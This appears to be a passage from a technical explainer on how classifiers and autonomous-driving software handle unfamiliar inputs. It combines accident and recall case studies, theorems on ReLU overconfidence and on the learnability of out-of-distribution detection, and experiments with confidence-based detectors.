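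An earlier warning would have given the car room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 23 metres away and moving at 19 metres per second. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop, even if full braking had started at once. At 3.9 seconds, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, including the time the software took to build up to full braking. The label had already changed twice by then, so a rule that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing would have had time to work. How often such a rule would slow the car needlessly depends on how often labels also change for harmless objects such as bushes.

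The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking system on, put two people in each car and limited tests to 25 mph (40 km/h). It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Because the crash had prompted the revisions, the simulation is weak evidence of how the car would respond to another unusual pedestrian.

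A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may well have been rare in the training data for Uber's system, but the NTSB attributes much of the failure to how Uber's engineers designed the path prediction. A better confidence score wouldn't have helped unless the rest of the software had used it.

### A pickup truck facing backwards

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup. The pickup faced backwards and was angled across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

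Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to the two trucks pointing in different directions. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. Waymo's account mentions no warning, stop or request for help before either collision, so the cars probably failed without signalling a problem.

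Both Waymo cars ran the same software, so the same oddly towed vehicle led both to make the same wrong prediction. After the first collision, nobody warned the second car in time. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver when the company published its account, so such events were rare. But Waymo doesn't report how many oddly towed vehicles its cars had passed safely, and nobody can estimate how reliably the cars handled them without that number.

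### Floods and closed freeways

A car can detect a hazard and still respond unsafely. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over the defect, described as slowing but not stopping. The filing names no location, but the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* links the recall to severe weather in San Antonio.

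Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) rather than change the detector. It used weather information and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. This reduces service somewhat, but it works even when a car's cameras fail to recognise water. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

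Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in July 2026 after some drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The filing mentions no collisions.

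Waymo says the May events may have happened because the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, because it didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error, perhaps made with high confidence. If a car recognised the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, the error was in planning, and a low-confidence output from its vision network wouldn't necessarily have helped. It is also doubtful that these inputs were unfamiliar, since American freeways have many construction zones. The cars may have misjudged something well represented in their training data.

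With the remedy, Waymo's software responds to uncertainty by slowing the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, without having to confirm this first. Waymo also improved how its cars recognize these zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. All its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Correct warnings can also burden patients. Google developed a network that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. They found a conflict between the minimum image quality the system required and the photographs that clinics with limited resources could produce.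 NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* attributes ungradable images to poor lighting and describes the burden on patients in time, money and travel.

Rejecting a dark photograph is reasonable, since a network that graded it anyway might miss disease. But the patient may then have to travel to a specialist in another town, even if the eye is healthy. Thailand has few retina specialists for its millions of people with diabetes, so these referrals also take up appointments that other patients need. The system could perform well on clear photographs and still be of little use in a clinic that can't darken a room.

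In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional retina specialists also reviewed every image as a safety measure. This protects patients from the network's confident errors, but it takes up specialists' time even when the network is right. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred. That total combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many patients were referred only because of an ungradable image.

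Better lighting or a second photograph might avoid some of these journeys. Beede and colleagues argue for studying a system in working clinics, as well as measuring its accuracy, before deploying it widely. A patient whose image is rejected in a clinic still needs a diagnosis, but laboratory tests can count such a rejection as a success for the monitor.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a surge in these requests, which led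 to a backlog.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They performed well for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Its vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers' erratic driving, as well as stops at dark signals.

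San Francisco's transport agency and its emergency, fire and police departments described the harm in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to an active fire, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says these figures are incomplete and the effects of stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

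Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became congested. City dispatchers made 31 calls to it, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent a large majority of that time waiting. One employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. In at least four cases, first responders moved the cars themselves. The power cut had already increased emergency calls by about 40% and calls for the fire department by 58%.

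Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", with too many cars needing help at once. This seems largely right. The power cut was unusual, and the cars responded cautiously. Stopping to request help could have been a sensible fallback for one car at one junction, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars did it at the same time.

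### How a fleet overloads its fallback

The effect can be large even if every request for help is reasonable. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer. If each car asks once an hour on an ordinary day, about 6.7 assistants are busy on average (800 × 0.5 / 60). If the cars ask independently, the number of busy assistants has a standard deviation of about 2.6, the square root of 6.7. All 20 would almost never be busy at once, so 20 looks like more than enough.

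Now a power cut makes every car ask after each five minutes of driving. The 20 assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, so they need 20 minutes to serve all 800 cars once. In each 20-minute cycle, a car drives for 5 minutes and stands still for the other 15. At any moment, about 600 of the 800 cars are stationary. In general, with N cars, c assistants, s minutes for each answer and d minutes of driving between requests, the share of cars standing still once all the assistants are busy is about

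1 − (c × d) / (N × s).

Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave half the cars standing. Avoiding a backlog would take more than 70 assistants, over ten times as many as the average load on an ordinary day. (The real numbers for December aren't public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.)

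The model also assumes, optimistically, that a car can leave as soon as it gets an answer, but in San Francisco some robotaxis blocked others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each car as independent.

Laboratory tests usually miss this problem because they score images separately. A monitor's rejection rate for a year can be 1% whether the rejections are spread evenly or all come in one evening, but a shared fallback might handle the first pattern easily and fail under the second. Aviation could face a similar difficulty if fog led the runway detectors of several approaching aircraft to reject their images at the same time. Each go-around might be safe by itself, but air traffic controllers would have to find room for all of them.

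Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights. This should shorten the queue of requests, and knowing about the blackout gives a car a good reason to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But the change also removes a human check from junctions where the car might be wrong. It doesn't prepare the fleet for a different kind of emergency, such as the earthquake that San Francisco's agencies mention, when cars might meet damaged roads and closed routes as well as dark lights.

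### The requests for help that nobody can count

Public documents rarely record a car that slows for a strange object, gets an answer from a remote assistant and drives on. Accident reports and recalls therefore overrepresent cases in which the warning was missing, late or disruptive. They can show that a failure is possible, and often how it happened, but not how frequently warnings work.

Some companies hold data that would help, but they publish little of it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote assistance. All seven replied, but according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey said that none had disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Waymo at first claimed that its count of cars stalled during the power cut was confidential. It released the count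 three weeks later but maintained that its regular reports were confidential.

Waymo's released figures don't give a rejection rate. Dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 dark signals wouldn't produce one, because the count includes stops with other causes and excludes waits of less than two minutes. The figures also don't show how often the assistant changed a car's plan after a confirmation request. Suppose the cars had asked for confirmation at 700 of the dark signals. If the assistant approved the car's plan in 690 cases, the requests might have prevented ten bad decisions while causing 690 unnecessary waits. If the assistant changed the plan in 300 cases, the requests would look much more valuable.

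Waymo said in its filing that only expert review of each stop could determine whether a car needed to request the remote assistance it received. San Francisco's agencies want to take part in such reviews and have asked the commission to reject the industry's confidentiality claims for stops on public roads. The agencies still lack the location and duration of each stop on 20 December, and assume that up to 64 of the cars needed someone to come and move them.

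## Why standard networks become more confident far from their training data

If an out-of-distribution (OOD) input lies far enough from the training data, the network's confidence will almost certainly be close to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, which include many standard image classifiers.

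### The theorem and its conditions

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the whole network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, so the logits are

f(x) = Vx + a,

where x is the input, V is a matrix with one row for each class, and a is a list of constants. V and a change only when a unit switches. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Flat boundaries enclose each region, which makes it convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. Convolutions, pooling and the skip connections of residual networks all preserve this structure.

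The theorem concerns what happens when every value in an input x is multiplied by the same number α. Suppose that in no region does V have two identical rows. Then for almost every x, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows. ("Almost every" leaves out exceptional directions in which two classes tie exactly. They have zero volume, so a randomly chosen direction has no chance of being one.)

### The proof

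The points αx form a ray from the origin, and this ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There are only finitely many regions, and the ray can't return to one it has left, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for class k. Each logit is therefore linear in α, with slope v_k · x. The rows all differ, so for almost every x one class has a larger slope than all the others.

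The gap between that class and any other then grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay fixed and stop mattering. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes).

Every gap grows without limit, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The proof does not depend on the training data, so the result holds for any weights that meet the condition, regardless of how accurate the network is or how many photographs it was trained on.

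The condition can fail if two classes share the steepest row, in which case the gap between them stays constant and the confidence stays below 1. This happens, for example, when every unit in some layer is off throughout the region, since V is then all zeros. A layer with three units could easily be all off in some directions, but this is much less likely with hundreds. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for normally trained networks. A failure in one region affects only the rays that end there.

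### A two-class example

Two ReLU units are enough to build a classifier with one input x and logits x and −x, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For positive x, the gap between the logits is 2x, so the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). If all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the confidence at the edge of the training data, x = 1, is 0.88. It rises to 0.9975 at x = 3, and at x = 10 it is about 2 billionths below 1.

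With temperature scaling, confidence still approaches 1 as x grows. With T = 10, the gap becomes 2x/10 and the confidence at x = 10 falls to 0.88, but at x = 100 it is still within about 2 in a billion of 1. Confidence also falls to 0.55 at x = 1, where the network has training data. A fixed temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't make the network less confident at x = 100 than at x = 1.

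A reject threshold fails because the order is wrong. A threshold of 0.85 accepts x = 10. Raising it to 0.9999 rejects every training input and still accepts x = 10. No threshold in this example accepts any of the familiar inputs while rejecting the distant ones. (Not every classifier behaves like this. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far away.)

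### Images can't go infinitely far

Multiplying an image by α > 1 makes it brighter, but pixel values have a maximum. If they run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 turns white at α = 2, and a camera can't produce the images that larger values of α would give. The theorem gives no general value for how large α must be, so it doesn't show what happens on real images. It applies more directly to inputs without a tight upper limit, such as a blood test result typed without its decimal point.

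Hein and colleagues point out this limitation. To measure how much scaling was needed, they multiplied images of random noise by increasing values of α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Even networks trained to give low confidence on noise eventually reached 99.9%, as the theorem predicts.

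They then moved the scaled images back into the permitted range. Normally trained networks still gave a confidence above 95% to between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending on the dataset. These are valid images, so the problem also occurs within the permitted range, but they are odd ones. At α = 8.1, nearly 88% of the values in a noise image hit the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with darker specks. A failing camera might produce something like that, but the result is little evidence of how networks would treat an unfamiliar traffic sign.

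### Why confidence still separates many unfamiliar images

Softmax confidence works better on ordinary photographs than the theorem might suggest. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that it separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, depending on the dataset and network, where random guessing would score 50%. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improve on this by only 1 to 5 points.

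The explanation starts with the last layer, where the network has already turned the image into a vector z of feature values. Each class has a weight vector, and the class's logit is the length of z times the length of the weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Training tends to spread the class vectors evenly, so with three classes they point about 120 degrees apart. Familiar images cluster along these vectors, and the wide spaces between them give low confidence.

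To test whether this arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three handwritten digits with the class vectors frozen in various positions, then showed it pictures of clothes. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC was high only when the vectors were evenly spread or free to move during training.

Unfamiliar images often land in the low-confidence spaces because a deep network discards whatever doesn't help it tell its training classes apart. A shirt has few of the strokes and loops that distinguish digits, so it activates the digit features weakly or in odd combinations. Pearce and colleagues summarise this in a simplified formula for K classes,

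confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−m(c + 1/(K − 1)))),

where m is the length of z (the strength of the features) and c is the cosine of the angle to the nearest class vector (how familiar their combination is). With ten classes, a familiar image might have m = 10 and c = 0.9, which gives a confidence of 0.9996. An unfamiliar one with m = 4 and c = 0.5 gets 0.56. If m now rises to 20 while c stays at 0.5, the confidence jumps to 0.99996. This is how the formula fits with the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Scaling an input up eventually makes m as large as one likes, and a large m outweighs an unfamiliar combination. Unfamiliar photographs of normal brightness tend to have a small m.

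In a more exhaustive test, Pearce and colleagues shrank the digits to 9 × 9 black and white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible images. They drew 2²⁷ (more than 100 million) at random and examined those with the highest confidence. All of these were noisy but contained features that resembled digits. This is good evidence for the filtering effect, but even at this small size, the sample covers only about one in 18 quadrillion of the possible images.

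They also estimated why the AUROC falls short of 100%. They trained an 18-layer network on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. The average AUROC was 88.4%, using a score similar to confidence that takes all the class probabilities into account. They attribute 4.2 points of the shortfall to the softmax layer, which gives high confidence to some unusual features and low confidence to some familiar but ambiguous images. They attribute the other 7.4 points to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce nearly the same z, so no score computed from z alone can tell them apart.

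The figure for overlap is the loss that remained even with their best model of the familiar features, so a better model might have reduced it. The split between the softmax layer and overlap also varies widely. The network trained on clothes lost 9.7 points to the softmax layer and 1.5 to overlap, while one trained on 100 kinds of object lost 2.0 and 17.5. Networks first trained on a large general collection of photographs scored 99% or more on average, but they only had to distinguish subjects as different as satellite images, pets and bean leaves.

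Pearce and colleagues studied unrelated datasets and caution that confidence may work less well on other kinds of OOD input. The decorative blue board on the Indian road is a likely example, since it probably activates much the same features as a direction sign.

### Averaging over the weights

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian treatment uses a probability distribution over weights instead and averages the predictions. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proved that this averaging keeps the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below a fixed limit, less than 1, as the input is scaled up.

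The two-class example shows how. Its probability for the first class is σ(wx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and w = 2. Now suppose w is uncertain and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation s. A standard approximation gives, for positive x,

confidence ≈ σ(2x / √(1 + πs²x²/8)).

For large x the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio levels off. With s = 1, the confidence is 0.84 at x = 1 and never goes above about 0.96.

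A limit of 0.96 would still pass most thresholds. Making the weight more uncertain lowers the limit, but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. With s = 4, the limit is 0.69 and the confidence at x = 1 is only 0.68. Real networks can lower confidence far from the training data with less effect on familiar inputs, because they have many weights and the training data determine some combinations of them more precisely than others. Confidence on familiar inputs still falls, though. When Kristiadi and colleagues tested four two-class image problems, average confidence on noise scaled up by a factor of 100 fell from 99% or more to between 51% and 68%, and average confidence on familiar images fell from between 94% and 100% to between 67% and 81%.

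The method takes little computation, and treating only the last layer this way is enough. Engineers can add it to a trained network, and under the approximations in the proof it doesn't change which class the network predicts. But the proof covers only two classes. With ten classes of handwritten digits, the last-layer version still gave 99.9% confidence to noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000. A version that covered all layers reduced this to 56%, but took more than 20 times the computing time for each prediction.

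The gain on realistic unfamiliar images was small. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the last-layer version raised the AUROC from 95.8% to 96.4%. It also can't fix feature overlap, because two images with the same z get the same averaged output.

### When no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs

A different architecture or a better score might avoid these weaknesses, so learning theorists have studied what any algorithm could achieve. In their setting, the algorithm receives samples only from the familiar distribution, not the unfamiliar one, and must produce a rule that accepts or rejects new inputs. Its only other information is that the pair of distributions belongs to some collection of possible pairs.

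In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable. They call it learnable for a collection of paired in-distribution and OOD distributions if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of samples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair. Ordinary classification can have such a guarantee for all distributions, but they prove that OOD detection cannot.

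One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose smeared signs make up 20% of familiar images and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and the smeared signs in the two groups are indistinguishable. If 1% of the inputs on the road are unfamiliar, accepting all smeared signs causes errors on 0.2% of inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 19.8%. If 99% are unfamiliar, the two error rates swap. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot choose the right rule for both.

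Fang and colleagues show that out-of-distribution detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could come from both distributions. For the fully connected networks they study, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but this offers little practical reassurance because there are so many possible images. There are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel, a number with about 7,400 digits. In the simplest case, with one familiar class, the network would also have to be flexible enough to represent almost every way of dividing those images into accepted and rejected.

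Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. They placed no limit on the rules an algorithm may use and let the number of samples it needs depend on the pair of distributions. Even so, detection is impossible to learn if the only assumption is that the distributions don't overlap. Unfamiliar inputs could lie in the gaps between familiar samples, however many of those samples the algorithm has seen. A rule that accepts inputs in the gaps may therefore accept all the unfamiliar ones, but rejecting them may exclude most new familiar inputs.

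They also show that if a share α of test inputs is unfamiliar, then for every algorithm there are pairs on which its expected error is at least about α(1 − α). Accepting every input gives an error of exactly α. With one unfamiliar input in 1,000, these errors are 0.000999 and 0.001, so in the worst case even the best algorithm barely improves on having no detector.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

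The most intuitive extra assumption is that every unfamiliar input lies further than some known distance τ from every familiar one. An algorithm can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training sample and accept only inputs inside these balls. No unfamiliar input can fall inside one, and with enough samples the balls cover nearly all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri work through several assumptions of this kind.

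| Assumption | Do enough samples eventually suffice? | Can one number of samples suffice for every case? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how abruptly one of the two probability densities changes | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
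| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, and a convex familiar region over which probability is spread as a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Covering a space of inputs with samples can take an enormous number of them. Covering a unit square with discs of radius 0.1 takes at least 32 discs, and covering a ten-dimensional unit cube with balls of the same radius takes at least 3.9 billion. An image has thousands of dimensions. Real photographs occupy only a thin part of that space, which reduces the number of samples needed, but nobody knows exactly how thin that part is.

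The assumptions about density fail if photographs lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values, as many researchers suspect, because their distribution then has no density in that space. Convexity is also doubtful for raw images, since it would require the average of any two familiar photographs, which looks like a double exposure, to count as familiar.

The gap is plausible for far OOD inputs such as static, but much less plausible for near ones, because thick fog can almost erase the difference between a known and an unknown sign. An engineer also can't confirm the gap from the training data, because it depends on inputs that nobody has collected. Fang and colleagues describe the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question, which Garov and Chaudhuri's results on gradually changing densities partly answer.

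Detectors can score well on benchmarks despite the impossibility results, because those results concern the worst pair in a very large collection and a benchmark tests only a few fixed pairs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. That seems likely, but if so, a high score on one pair of datasets is weak evidence about another pair that may lack those properties.

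### Why density models can prefer foreign data

When the density of familiar inputs changes gradually, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm estimates that density and accepts the regions where it is high. Engineers can try the same approach with a deep generative model, a network that learns the probability density of its training images. The model should assign a low density to an unfamiliar image, and the monitor could then reject the image without using the classifier.

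In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that generative models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. For one simplified type of model, they showed that the effect would persist whatever parameter values training produced. They concluded that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images rather than their content.

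Low-level statistics could produce this result. An image of 32 × 32 colour pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that in the training data each value is independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model matches this distribution exactly. Each value x then lowers the log density by x²/2 from its maximum. This reduction averages 0.5 per value, or 1,536 for the whole image. For foreign images with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the reduction averages only 0.125 per value, or 384 in total. A typical foreign image therefore has a log density 1,152 higher than a typical training image. The house numbers fit this pattern, since they have a similar average to the CIFAR-10 images and vary less.

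In that calculation, the true density is higher for the foreign images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject this explanation for real images in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). According to Fang and colleagues' summary, they argue that it is implausible for relevant foreign data to lie where the true density is high, and that very small errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failure.

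Small errors can be enough to make a model assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to its training data. For example, a model might describe the training photographs perfectly, except that once in 1,000 times it would generate a house number instead. This lowers the log density of each training image by about 0.001, which is too little to notice. If house numbers vary so little that their log density, taken by themselves, is 1,000 higher than that of a typical photograph, the factor of 1 in 1,000 lowers it by only 7. The model then assigns house numbers a far higher density than its training photographs. If so, more training may not help much, because the error barely changes the training loss.

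Some later methods compare two densities, in the hope that the low-level statistics cancel out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tests such detectors on images of house numbers at different brightness levels, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. One version had an AUROC of 91.3% at normal brightness and 29.6% at a fifth of it, which is much worse than guessing. Another scored 99.5% on dark images but 31.2% on images 1.8 times as bright as normal. The paper's proposed method was steadier, ranging from 80.7% to 96.5%. Testing the first detector only at normal brightness would not have revealed the problem.

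## What experiments show about confidence scores and monitors

Theorems about how networks behave far from their training data do not establish how often real images cause confident errors. To measure this, researchers train networks and record their confidence on unfamiliar images. The results depend heavily on which images they choose.

### Fooling images and the first baseline

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune drew attention to confident errors in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They changed artificial images step by step, keeping the changes that raised a classifier's confidence in some class. The resulting images looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but classifiers gave many of them a confidence above 99%. The search selected these images from a huge number of candidates, so a camera is unlikely to produce one by accident, and the experiment does not show that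 confident errors are common.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel used ordinary datasets and found that softmax confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers and for images from other datasets than for right answers. Comparing confidence with a threshold became the baseline for later detectors. Li, Lu and colleagues write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this method remains highly competitive, even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

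The baseline's performance also depends on the network. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and measured how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from three kinds of unfamiliar image. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Network | Varied photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | House numbers | Random noise |
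| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 86.7 | 95.3 | 99.0 |
| VGG16 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 33.0 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 97.7 |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 83.8 |

Noise images, which look nothing like photographs, were the easiest case for DenseNet-121, but VGG16 gave noise a higher confidence than a familiar photograph in about two thirds of pairs. With VGG16, a threshold that rejected 95% of the noise images would also have rejected 97.7% of the familiar ones. Two more elaborate detectors did even worse on VGG16, with AUROCs of about 6%. An engineer who tested a detector on DenseNet-121 and then switched to VGG16 would have to test it again from scratch.

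### Training a network to be unsure about noise

A direct remedy for overconfidence is to add noise to the training set and penalise confident predictions on it. Hein and colleagues tested two versions of this method alongside their theorem on ReLU networks.

They call the simpler version confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of the images in each training step are ordinary and half are noise, and training reduces

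average of −log(probability of the right class) on ordinary images + average of log(confidence) on noise images.

The first term is the usual training loss. The second is 0 when the network's confidence on noise is 1, and falls to log(0.1) = −2.3 when all ten classes get the same probability. Training therefore pushes the confidence on noise towards 0.1, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Hein and colleagues made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast.

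A network can learn to give low confidence on the noise images in its training set and still give high confidence on slightly different ones. The other version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), is designed to prevent this. For each noise image, it first searches for a nearby image on which the network's confidence is as high as possible, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search takes 40 small steps, each in a direction that raises confidence. Training then lowers the network's confidence on that image.

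Hein and colleagues used each training method to train a network on CIFAR-10, then measured the network's average confidence on several kinds of image. They used a longer search of 200 steps for the images near noise.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Most confident image found near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
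| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 (other animals and objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA reduced average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, but the search still found images close to the noise with an average confidence of 0.985. Testing on noise alone, even on a million samples, would probably not have revealed them. With ACET, the images the search found had an average confidence of 0.112. Neither method made the network noticeably less accurate on familiar images.

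The figure of 0.112 is an average over the images that the search found. A better search might find images with higher confidence, so the figure isn't a guarantee. Certified training replaces the search with a proven upper limit. The protection also weakens farther from the noise. On a network trained on house numbers, ACET held average confidence near noise to 0.101, but when Hein and colleagues scaled noise images up and moved them back into the permitted pixel range, the same network gave more than 95% confidence to half of them.

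Neither method helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but belong to different classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the network accepted 71.5% of CIFAR-100 images after ordinary training and 71.1% after ACET. Similarly, for a network trained on handwritten digits, ACET cut average confidence on pictures of clothes from 0.654 to 0.239, but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752.

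This is expected from the training loss. A network only has to tell photographs from noise to be unsure about noise, and CIFAR-100 images are photographs. The decorative blue board on the Indian road also looks much more like a direction sign than like noise, so ACET would probably not have fixed that case.

### Training on real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich replaced the noise with a large collection of real images in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019). The network is trained to do its usual task on familiar images and to give every class the same probability on the outliers. In their tests, its confidence was often also low on outliers that it had not seen in training.

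Outlier Exposure can lower accuracy in ways that the usual tests don't measure. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier photographs added. Outlier Exposure improved the detection of new classes on most of their datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But it lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on familiar objects under new conditions, such as in damaged or restyled images.

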